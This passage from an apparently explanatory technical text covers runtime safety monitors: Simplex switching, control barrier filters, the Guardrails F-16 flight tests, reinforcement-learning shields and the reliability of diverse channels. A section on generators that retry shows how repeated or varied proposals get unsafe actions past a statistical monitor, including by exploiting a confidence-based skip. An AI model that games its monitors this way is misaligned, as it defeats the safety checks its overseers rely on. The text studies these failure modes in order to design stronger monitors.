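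The first case study uses simulated robots that start around a circle of radius 10. Each has to reach the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of another robot. Both controllers plan by numerical optimisation, and the team stopped the optimisation early to make the controllers unreliable. In a run with seven robots, the backup's plan at the eleventh step would have made two robots cross paths. The module rejected it, and the stored plan kept all seven apart. In a run with twelve robots, the module rejected ten plans, yet every robot reached its target and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

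In the second study, simulated F-16s fly towards one another across a circle. The backup controller is adapted from a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft that was compressed into neural networks. The table gives the closest approach between any two aircraft with the networks alone and with Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

| Aircraft | Networks alone | Black-Box Simplex |
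|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both Black-Box Simplex and the networks alone were safe. The smaller separation under Black-Box Simplex was an advantage because the aircraft could fly close to their intended straight courses, while the networks alone sent them on wide detours.

The fifteen-aircraft result meets the limit by only half a foot, so almost any error in the model would break it. The limit is, however, three times the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision. Computing time is a bigger difficulty. The team's laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated fifteen in turn, it could look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions, and crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. A real system would probably need much faster or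 parallel hardware, or it would have to rely on stored plans much of the time.

A rejected plan also switches every robot or aircraft to its backup controller, even if only two are in danger. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues repeated the robot experiment twenty times for each group size. With twelve robots, an average of only 8 per cent reached their targets, which suggests that the successful run described above was unusual. With thirteen or more, none did, because the backup drove all the robots out of the circle, the primary controller briefly regained control, and then the backup took over again. The safety theorem still applied, even though the robots made no progress.

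The solution was to mix the two plans. The module puts one robot back on its stored plan, checks the group again and continues robot by robot until the combined plan passes. At worst, every robot ends up on its stored plan, which is already known to be safe. The success rate rose to 99 per cent with twelve robots and 59 per cent with sixteen. The repeated checks take more computing time, and the method would not suit a task that all the robots must either complete or abandon together.

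### Control barrier functions and the nearest safe command

Even in a mixed plan, each robot follows one controller or the other. A safety filter adjusts the command itself, and many filters calculate the adjustment with a control barrier function, a function h that is zero or more inside the safe set and that satisfies a condition on how fast it may fall:

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function that equals zero when h does. The condition lets h fall quickly well inside the safe set, only slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge, so the system never crosses it. h must respond directly to the command. The car's distance from the wall cannot serve as h by itself, because acceleration changes the speed first and the distance only afterwards.

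The function h = −2x − v² from the car example does respond directly. If α(h) is a constant a times h, the condition for an acceleration u while the car moves forward becomes

−2v(1 + u) + ah ≥ 0

At 8 metres from the wall and 3 m/s, h is 7. With a = 1, the barrier condition is −6(1 + u) + 7 ≥ 0, so u can be at most about 0.17. The filter then chooses the permitted command closest to the primary controller's desired command, u_des, by minimising (u − u_des)² subject to the barrier condition and the limits of the engine and brakes. It reduces a full-throttle command (u_des = 1) to about 0.17 and passes a gentle braking command unchanged.

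Mathematicians call this a quadratic program, because it minimises a squared quantity under linear constraints. A reader can solve it by hand when there is only one command, but with several actuators and rules a computer has to solve it at every step, which standard methods do efficiently. The car's program always has a solution in the safe set, because full braking makes the first term of the condition zero. Designers have to prove a similar guarantee for any other system. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller in case the computer finds no solution.

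The constant a determines how early the filter acts. With a = 10, the car could use full throttle at 8 metres. Half a second later, with h down to 0.50, the filter would require it to brake at about 0.29 m/s² or more. A much larger value would make the filter act abruptly again, like a switch. It would also be unsafe at ten updates a second, because when a is above about 10, the filter can permit a command that takes h below zero before the next update.

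### Guardrails on the VISTA F-16

Aircraft rarely have a convenient formula for h. An implicit filter can use a simulated recovery instead, but to write the barrier condition it must also calculate how a small change in the present state would affect the whole recovery path. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, found that this scales poorly to aircraft models, and built a filter called Guardrails that does without it. Guardrails takes a weighted average of the pilot's command and the backup's:

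u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_backup, with λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0

Here h is the smallest margin that the simulated recovery would leave, and the positive constant β sets how sharply control shifts. When the margin is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies almost unaided. When βh is 0.7, the pilot and the backup have about equal weight. When the recovery would only just succeed, λ reaches 1 and the backup has full control, which is why the proof holds whatever the pilot does.

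The team and the US Air Force Test Pilot School tested Guardrails at Edwards Air Force Base on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for trying out flight software. They flew fourteen test scenarios in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024, with a human pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits. Singletary and colleagues believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

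The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter. Level flight keeps the aircraft between an altitude floor and ceiling, and the turn takes it away from a geofence, the edge of a forbidden area. Hobbs and colleagues note that in systems with separate monitors, an aircraft may avoid the ground by crossing a geofence. Using one manoeuvre for every rule avoids this problem. But the geofence in these tests was a straight line. Inside a closed area, an aircraft that turned round would eventually reach the opposite side.

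| Limits in force | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Commands stayed within the limits, but the measured load passed them by fractions of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 ft | Tried to fly through the ceiling, then the floor | The aircraft stayed between them, with mild oscillation near the limits |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll into it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned and flew parallel to the boundary |
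| Geofence and floor | Approached both at once, nose about 5 degrees down | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up, until the pilot took over and ended the test |
| Geofence, altitude and load | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one test for 10 minutes | The aircraft respected the geofence and floor, with small overshoots in load |

Singletary and colleagues report a 100 per cent success rate. The aircraft stayed within the altitude and geofence limits throughout, although the paper plots the closest approaches without giving their values. The aircraft exceeded its load limit of 4 g by a few tenths of a g, because Guardrails capped only the commanded load and its model assumed that the real load would approach the command without passing it. That overshoot hardly matters in a fighter that can turn at nearly 9 g, but the same error at a structural limit could be serious. The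 team suggests adding a margin or using a better model of the controls.

In one combined test, the pilot reached the altitude floor in a steep turn and pulled back for more than 4 g. Guardrails held the command to 4 g, and the aircraft still stayed above the floor. Guardrails could enforce both limits because the simulated recovery that determines when it intervenes must also stay within the load cap.

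The pilot kept considerably more control in the altitude test than in the geofence test. In the geofence test, λ stayed close to 1 while he tried to roll into the forbidden area, so the blend worked much like a switch. In the altitude test, λ never reached 1, and the aircraft bounced gently up and down when he pushed against the floor. Each time the backup moved the aircraft away from the limit, λ fell, the pilot's command regained weight and the aircraft descended again. This resembles a slow, mild form of chatter. A sharper blending function or a more forceful backup would reduce it, but the team chose to preserve the pilot's control near the limit. Guardrails also intervened earlier than necessary as the aircraft descended toward the floor.

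The model treated the aircraft as a point mass and ignored wind and changes in airspeed. Some tests produced rapid losses of speed, and Singletary and colleagues suggest limiting pitch and angle of attack to prevent them. This was more a failure of validation than of control, because Guardrails had no rule against losing speed. The paper presents the system as a supervisor for AI pilots, but no AI pilot flew in these tests. The developers wrote up their own results, and Singletary runs a company that develops this kind of technology. Even if the fourteen scenarios had been a random sample of flights, fourteen successes would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 19 per cent.

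### What the primary controller gives up

Switching takes away all of the primary controller's authority late, while filtering and blending take away part of it sooner. For example, the car's primary controller might demand full throttle when the car is 8 metres from the wall and moving at 3 m/s. With a switch, the controller gets full throttle for half a second, then the car brakes fully and comes within a metre of the wall after about 2.8 seconds. With a barrier filter at a = 1, the controller never gets more than 0.17 of full throttle, the braking builds up smoothly, and the car takes about 3.0 seconds to reach the same point. Hobbs and colleagues simulated both methods on this kind of car and also found that the filter was gentler and slightly more conservative.

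They suggest comparing overrides by how long they are active, how much they change the command, how close to the limit they act and how large a safe set they leave. In the car example, the switch does better on the first measure and the filter on the second. The choice depends on what the primary controller is for. A pilot flying along a boundary for several minutes benefits from keeping partial control. An unconscious pilot cannot use partial control, so a switch can take over completely without any loss to the pilot.

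Blending also assumes that a mixture of two commands makes sense. If the pilot steers left around an obstacle and the backup would steer right, an equal mixture points straight at it. The proof still holds, because the backup gains full control while escape is still possible, but the aircraft may pass closer to the obstacle than it would under either controller alone. Some commands cannot be mixed at all. A weapon either fires or does not, so a monitor can only permit or block the shot.

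## Shields in reinforcement learning: vetoing one action at a time

Many machines choose from a list of separate actions, such as opening or closing a valve, which a safety filter cannot blend. A shield handles these choices by vetoing actions. Software computes the shield from a formal rule and a model of the environment, and the shield then determines which actions the machine may take in each state.

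Researchers use shields mostly in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that Neural Simplex uses. The learning program, called an agent, develops a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) that earns as much total reward as possible. While learning, it tries some harmful actions. Designers can penalize these actions, but the agent discovers a penalty only by incurring it and may still choose an unsafe action after training. Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015 for programs that respond continuously to their surroundings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to learning agents.

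### Building a shield for a water tank

Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent controls the inflow valve and must learn to save energy. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre a second whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

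Engineers first write these rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "always" and X means "one step later", which here is one second. The rule for closing the valve is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must also be closed two and three seconds from now. A similar formula applies to opening the valve, and two simpler ones require the level to stay between 0 and 100 litres.

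A program translates the rules into an automaton, a simple machine whose state records the history needed to apply them. The tank's automaton has six states because it tracks whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one second, two seconds, or three or more.

The shield also needs a coarse model of the tank, which divides the water level into 100 one-litre bands. In one second the level can fall by up to a litre with the valve closed, or rise by up to two litres with it open. The model leaves out energy use because the safety rules don't depend on it. Six valve states and 100 levels make 600 combinations. Two more states, one for a broken rule and one for a tank that behaves in a way the model doesn't allow, bring the total to the 602 that Alshiekh and colleagues report.

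The software treats these states as positions in a two-player game. Each second the agent sets the valve, and its opponent, the environment, chooses any change in level that the model allows. The agent loses if it breaks a rule. The winning region contains every state from which the agent can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. This region is the discrete counterpart of the viability kernel, with the worst possible disturbances included.

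The software finds the winning region by working backwards from the states that break a rule. The automaton treats any level below 1 litre as unsafe. If the valve has been closed for two seconds and the level is between 1 and 2 litres, the valve has to stay closed for another second, in which the level could fall below 1 litre. This state is therefore outside the winning region. If the valve has been closed for one second and the level is between 2 and 3 litres, the tank could reach that state a second later, so this earlier state is also outside the winning region.

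One step further back, the valve has been open for at least three seconds and the level is between 3 and 4 litres. Closing the valve could lead to a lost state, but leaving it open could not, so the state is in the winning region and the shield forbids only closing. The software repeats this process until it finds no more lost states.

The upper limit follows from the same reasoning. Opening the valve means three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres a second, which raises the level by up to 6 litres if nothing flows out. The automaton counts any level above 99 litres as unsafe, so the valve may open only at 99 − 6 = 93 litres or below. Closing it means three seconds of outflow at up to 1 litre a second, so it may close only at 1 + 3 = 4 litres or above. Alshiekh and colleagues give both figures. The other two limits in the table, 2 and 97 litres, determine whether the valve can safely stay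 in its current position for one more second.

| Valve position for the last three seconds or more | Water level | What the shield permits |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Below 2 litres | Opening only |
| Closed | 2 to 93 litres | Either position |
| Closed | Above 93 litres | Staying closed only |
| Open | Below 4 litres | Staying open only |
| Open | 4 to 97 litres | Either position |
| Open | Above 97 litres | Closing only |

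Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if the environment could then cause a violation without departing from the model. The guarantee also depends on the model. If a faulty pipe let in 3 litres a second, the level could rise faster than the model allows. The game counts any such departure as a win for the agent, so the proof would no longer rule out a violation.

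### Acting before or after the agent chooses

A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. The two take almost the same work to compute. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) explains that a post-shield can pick its replacement from the pre-shield's list.

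For the tank, both kinds of shield have the same effect on the valve, because ruling out one of its two positions leaves only the other. When there are more than two actions, the choice of substitute matters. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lists several possibilities: a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the agent itself rates highest. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield picks the first safe one.

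A pre-shield leaves the final choice to the agent, but the learning algorithm must be able to accept a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield works with any algorithm and can protect an already trained agent, but it may reduce performance. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, report a case where pre-shielded agents outperformed post-shielded ones. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a post-shield added at deployment may force a robot into safe but inefficient behaviour.

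### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in small simulated worlds. In one, a robot had to visit coloured areas of a grid in order without hitting a wall or, in a larger version, a moving opponent. In another, a car learned to drive around a block. Each of these shields took two seconds or less to compute.

The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the simulation. In the water tank, agents found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield prevented the agent from breaking two rules about when to surface and did not change its score. In the 2018 version of the paper, Alshiekh and colleagues add a game modelled on *Pac-Man* and report that the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first attempt.

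These experiments show that a shield can make learning safer and faster, at least when its designers have an accurate model. For the grid worlds, the model was exact. In *Pac-Man*, the shield enforced the rule of avoiding the ghost, which is most of what makes the game difficult, so it solved much of the task before training began.

Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar with a simulated delivery drone. It had to avoid buildings and a second drone, which the shield's model treated as trying to collide with it. In results averaged over five runs, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a reward similar to the shielded agent's. The shielded agent reached that reward in a fraction of the time and never had a collision.

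### Shields that accept some risk

Treating every other aircraft as an attacker can leave a drone with no safe action at all. A probabilistic shield instead permits any action whose risk is below a chosen threshold. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of taking action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p_min(s′, h − 1)

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and p_min is the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from s′ in the remaining h − 1 steps. The sum covers every possible next state. If no action meets the threshold, the shield permits only the least risky ones. This fallback is sensible, but it no longer keeps the risk below the threshold.

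Koenighofer and colleagues tested three risk thresholds on a drone in a simulated wind, which had a 5 per cent chance of pushing it off course at each step. The shield looked 20 steps ahead. With a threshold of zero, the drone took a long detour around a building. With thresholds of 3 and 5 per cent, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls than the unshielded drone. At these two thresholds, it also learned faster and earned more reward than it did with no shield or with a threshold of zero.

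With a threshold of 5 per cent, the risk over the whole flight can still exceed 5 per cent, because the definition of p_min assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the present step, and nothing makes it do so. Koenighofer and colleagues give the example of an agent that must keep its total risk over four steps to 10 per cent, which it can do only by taking the risky action at most once. If that action carries a 10 per cent risk each time and the alternative carries none, the shield permits the risky action at every step, because the agent could still choose the safe one from then on. An agent that takes the risky action all four times has a 34 per cent chance of disaster.

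A stricter shield could keep a running total of the risks already taken. Koenighofer and colleagues say that such methods tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they block actions because of earlier risks even when those risks did no harm. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses such a total and gives the agent access to its remaining safety budget. Multiplying the budget for one episode by the number of episodes gives a bound on the risk over the whole of training, so a risk of one in a million per episode becomes a bound of 1 per cent over 10,000 episodes.

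### Where the model comes from

The theory of shielding is well developed, but Pranger and Könighofer report that reinforcement-learning researchers have seldom used it. They know of only one tool, their own Tempest, that computes shields for probabilistic environments. Tempest ran from the command line, while most researchers in the field work in Python. With the new library, a few lines of Python can produce a shield with, for example, a 5 per cent threshold over 15 steps. Users still have to supply a model of the environment in a specialised language, except for a family of grid worlds, for which the library generates the model automatically.

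Realistic models can also become very large. Koenighofer and colleagues say that state-of-the-art methods handle billions of states and that real applications may need far more. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) shows how quickly the number of states grows when a rule limits speed, acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) but the model records only position. The number grows because a shield needs two successive positions to work out a car's speed, three for its acceleration and four for its jerk.

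The straightforward method stores all of these positions. For a road with 100 positions, a limit on jerk would require up to 100⁴, or 100 million, histories. Cano and colleagues store one fewer position by checking each possible next position before the car moves there, which reduces the number to a million. They prove that, in general, no shield can work with less memory. They reduce the work further by solving for the speed limit first and discarding every history that breaks it before considering acceleration.

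Imperfect perception also increases the computation a shield needs. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) deals with agents whose vision system may misidentify the state. The shield receives a set of possible states and looks up the actions it permits for that set. The number of sets grows exponentially with the number of categories the vision system can report. Ten categories give 1,023 possible sets, and twenty give more than a million. The method therefore works better if the shield computes entries only for the sets that come up in operation.

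Another approach is to learn the model from experience. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its shield continuously as the agent gathers data. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an environment in which actions have uncertain results.) But the agent may have to try an action that the shield forbids to find out whether it is safe. A shield that allows this gives up some of the protection it was meant to provide during training.

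A shield cannot correct mislabeled states in its model, whatever method is used to compute it. Koenighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. A shield for a weapon would have the same limitation if the states in its model had labels such as "combatant" and "civilian".

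### What an agent learns behind a shield

Shields often speed up learning because the agent spends no time on actions that end in failure, but they can also slow it down. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that visits to unsafe states sometimes teach an agent about its task, and that a restrictive shield may keep the agent from finding the best policy.

A fixed shield does not stop a learning algorithm from converging. To the agent, the shield and the environment together are another environment, so an algorithm that converges in ordinary environments will also converge in this one. The policy it reaches is the best one for the shielded environment, but it may be unsafe without the shield. The argument requires a fixed shield, so it does not directly cover shields that adapt during training.

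When a post-shield overrides an agent, the agent needs a way to score the action that it proposed but did not carry out. Suppose the water-tank agent proposes opening the valve at 95 litres and the shield keeps it closed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to score the proposal. The agent can assign a penalty to opening, which teaches it to avoid that action but doesn't guarantee that the final policy will be free of unsafe choices. Or it can credit opening with the reward that it received for keeping the valve closed. The agent then has no reason to avoid opening, because the shield always substitutes a safe action. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in either case.

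In the larger grid world, only an agent that submitted three ranked actions and was not penalized when the shield corrected it found the best route. Agents trained with penalties learned worse routes. Training without penalties can therefore improve performance while making the agent more dependent on its shield.

A pre-shield has a different weakness. The agent never tries the forbidden actions, so it never learns how bad they are. Many simple agents keep a table estimating the value of each action in each state, often starting at zero. If every permitted action earns a negative reward, the estimates for those actions become negative while the estimates for the forbidden actions stay at zero. An agent that lost its shield would then rate the forbidden actions highest.

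*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* says that designers may discard the shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy, but recommends keeping it when the policy has no safety guarantee of its own. Neural networks usually have no such guarantee, and a policy learned behind a shield can be optimal there yet unsafe without it. Of Phan and colleagues' two pendulum networks, only the one penalised for its own unsafe commands could do without the override. Designers would need separate evidence that the unshielded policy is safe before removing the shield.

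Some overrides have to be removed after training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) notes that an override may depend on resources available only during training, such as heavy computation for planning. If the agent has not learned to act safely by the time training ends, the override will no longer be there to block its unsafe actions.

### Generators that try again

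An agent usually proposes one action at a time, but many newer systems generate a proposal, check it and try again if it fails. Others generate many proposals and keep one that passes. Wan and colleagues show that this can defeat a check that is reliable for any single proposal.

Suppose a monitor tests each proposal statistically and wrongly admits an unsafe one 5 per cent of the time. If a generator submits ten unsafe proposals and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

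1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If a test wrongly approves 5 per cent of unsafe actions and its errors are independent, the probability that it approves at least one of fifty unsafe proposals is 92 per cent. This can happen without a malicious generator, as long as the generator varies its proposals and is allowed to retry. If the errors are related, the probability after ten attempts ranges from 5 per cent, when the test makes the same mistake on every proposal, to 50 per cent, when no two mistakes coincide. Training could have a similar effect over a longer period, because the agent will learn to propose unsafe actions more often if the ones that pass the test earn more reward.

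A designer who knows the maximum number of attempts can make the test stricter. For ten attempts, an error rate of 0.5 per cent per proposal keeps the total at or below 5 per cent. As a more general solution, Wan and colleagues recommend certifying the whole set of permitted actions before the generator selects one. The error rate is then the probability that the set contains any unsafe action. They prove that this equals the chance of carrying out an unsafe proposal in the worst case, when the generator has access to the true state and selects the most damaging option, so retrying cannot increase it.

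They classify shielding as an example of this approach. The water tank's shield determines the permitted valve positions from the state alone, so repeatedly proposing a forbidden position has no effect. This protection fails if the generator has another way to control the valve or can influence the check. Wan and colleagues give the example of a monitor that skips its test whenever the generator reports high confidence, so a generator could get any action through by always doing so. The monitor can still safely use the generator's suggestions to shorten the list of permitted actions, because the remaining actions are still safe.

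### What a veto can and cannot enforce

All the rules so far state that something must never happen, which computer scientists call safety properties. Each violation occurs at a definite point. A liveness property states that something must eventually happen, such as a drone reaching its destination. No finite flight violates it, because the drone might still arrive later.

Fred Schneider's "Enforceable Security Policies" (2000) shows that this distinction limits any monitor whose only power is to stop a program. Such a monitor can judge only what the program has done so far. It can enforce "never send this file" by stopping the program just before the file goes out, but it cannot enforce "eventually send a reply". A program that has not replied yet might still do so, and stopping it would prevent the reply.

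A monitor that can edit a program's actions can do more. In *Edit Automata* (2005), Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker analyse monitors that can also suppress actions and insert new ones. For example, a shop might require that every order it ships is eventually paid for. An editing monitor can enforce this by holding back the shipping instruction until the payment arrives. This works because the instruction has no effect on the world while it waits in the computer. It would not work for a driver's command to brake, which is useless if a monitor delays it by a minute.

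The water tank's shield is more than a stopping monitor in this sense. "Never run dry" is a safety property, but the shield can enforce it only by opening the valve when the level is low. Because the valve must be either open or closed, the shield can open it by forbidding the closed position. If the shield could only block the agent's commands and leave the valve where it was, a closed valve would stay closed and the tank could run dry.

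Deadlines are a similar case. "The drone must arrive within 30 minutes" is formally a safety property, because the violation occurs at the end of the thirtieth minute. But a monitor cannot stop time from passing, so it has to make the drone arrive. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) enforces such rules by handing control to a backup controller while the backup can still meet the deadline. The guarantee rests on a proof that the backup can complete the task.

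When a task has no deadline, it is hard to say when a monitor should step in. Koenighofer and colleagues observe that any intervention may be premature, because the agent might have completed the task later on its own. A shield can at least keep the task possible, for instance by stopping a drone from draining its battery before it arrives. The drone will then arrive only if something else ensures that it keeps trying. For example, one can assume that the agent occasionally picks a permitted action at random, so that it eventually explores every option the shield leaves open.

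A governor that can only withhold fire has the powers of Schneider's monitor over each shot. It could enforce a duty to warn civilians before an attack, because that duty can be stated as a prohibition on firing before giving a warning, but it could not enforce a duty to collect the wounded afterwards, because that requires an action other than withholding fire.

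## How much reliability a monitor adds, and how that is shown

A monitor is useful only if it works when the controller fails, so engineers need to know how often the two fail together. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities. For example, a system might have two protective channels, either of which can make it safe. If each channel independently fails on one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the system has to act), both fail on one demand in a million.

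That figure is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that a failure of one channel doesn't change the other's chance of failing. If the second channel also fails in one tenth of the cases where the first does, the pair fails on one demand in 10,000. The second channel still makes failure ten times less likely, but multiplying the two channels' failure rates would understate the pair's failure rate by a factor of 100.

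### Why separately built channels fail together

Two channels can fail together even if they share no parts. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of demands are hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on none of the rest. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000. Even if chance alone decides which channels fail on a given hard demand, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands, or one in 10,000. In general,

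P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the channels' overall failure probabilities, and θ_A and θ_B are their probabilities of failing on a particular demand. The covariance term measures how much the demands that are hard for one channel also tend to be hard for the other. In this example it makes up 99 per cent of the total. Littlewood and Rushby note that engineers typically don't know the covariance and can't easily estimate it.

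The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, working separately from the same specification. Each program examined radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already undergone several million tests.

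Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at these individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

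Multiplying two versions' failure rates can badly underestimate how often they fail together. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on all 323 of those tests. Multiplying their failure rates gives an expected 0.3 joint failures in a million tests, so a designer who used version 20 to back up version 8 would have expected a large improvement and got none. Many other pairs never failed together.

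About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, each program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson blamed a gap in the students' knowledge of geometry, not the specification.

The experiment covered one problem, using programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs and that it did not show that multiple versions are useless. Littlewood and Rushby read the same data as evidence that the benefit can be considerable on average, but it is much harder to determine for a particular system. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments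 cannot justify the independence assumption at the reliability levels that life-critical systems need.

The question is current again because language models make programs easy to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to generate many versions from one specification. Versions from a single model could well share mistakes, as the students' programs did, so the ease of producing them is no evidence that they fail independently.

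### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is valid. The problem arose in the early 1990s, during assessment of the protection system for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The system's primary channel ran about 100,000 lines of software and had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary channel was hard-wired and much simpler. Either channel could shut down the reactor.

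They proposed that assessors estimate the probability that the simple channel contains any fault that could ever cause a critical failure, rather than estimate how often it fails. They call a channel with no such fault "perfect". The complex channel A has a failure probability p_A, and the simple channel B has a probability of imperfection p_B.

The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does. Then

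P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

The multiplication is valid because whether a channel is imperfect does not depend on the demand. If A fails today, today's demand was probably a hard one, but that is not evidence about whether B contains a fault. With p_A at one in 1,000 and p_B at one in 100, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. If one in 100 were instead B's failure rate, all of A's failures could fall on demands that B also fails, and the bound would be no better than one in 1,000.

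The result treats p_A and p_B as known numbers, but assessors have only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be connected. An assessor who sees A fail in testing may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so lose confidence in B as well. Littlewood and Rushby gather all such shared doubts into a term C, the probability of a fault common to both channels, and assume that such a fault always defeats the system. The bound becomes, approximately,

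P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

Their example uses 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for p_A and 10⁻² for p_B. Adding C to the product of p_A and p_B gives 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Lowering both p_A and p_B to 10⁻⁴ would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just above 10⁻⁵. British nuclear guidance recommends against claiming a probability below 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults, so beyond a certain point a better monitor hardly lowers the total that can be claimed.

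The weakest part of the argument is the value of p_B. It is a degree of belief, based on evidence such as a formal specification, a proof that the code meets it and a record of tests without a failure. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible, but admit that nobody had experience assessing such a probability. A single failure in the final tests refutes the claim of perfection, and they say developers must then replace the channel entirely. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the analysis to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. Although p_B is uncertain, it is easier to argue about than the covariance because designers can lower it by simplifying the monitor.

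Runtime assurance needs a slightly different formula, because the primary controller works continuously and does not wait for demands. Littlewood and Rushby bound the rate of undetected violations by

M₁ + F_A × P_B

F_A is the rate at which the controller breaks a safety rule, P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M₁ is the rate of failures from mechanisms the two share, such as sensors. In a Simplex system, the claim of perfection must also cover the switch and the backup controller, because detecting a problem does not correct it.

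Suppose the controller would break a rule once in 10,000 hours and the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. Multiplying the two gives one violation in ten million hours. If a shared sensor causes both to fail once in a million hours, the total rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ violations per hour, and the sensor accounts for more than 90 per cent of it.

Aircraft guidelines allow this kind of trade. They grade software by the harm its failure could cause, with Level A for the most critical functions. Littlewood and Rushby report that a Level A system may combine a Level C operational channel with a Level A monitor.

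### The price of unneeded vetoes

A missed detection causes harm only if the controller has also failed. A nuisance activation needs no such coincidence, and a monitor that runs many times a second has many opportunities to cause one. Littlewood and Rushby's bound on the rate of nuisance activations therefore contains no factor for the controller's reliability:

M₂ + F_B × P_B2

P_B2 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect in a way that can make it intervene without cause, F_B is the rate at which it does so if it is imperfect in this way, and M₂ covers shared mechanisms. The paper suggests that P_B2 might have to be as low as 10⁻⁶ if unneeded interventions have serious consequences. If testing can show that F_B is about 10⁻³, a P_B2 of about 10⁻³ may be enough. The total risk is found by multiplying the likelihood of each kind of failure by the loss it would cause and adding the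 results. An unneeded reactor shutdown mainly costs money, but an unneeded override of an aircraft's controls close to the ground could kill people.

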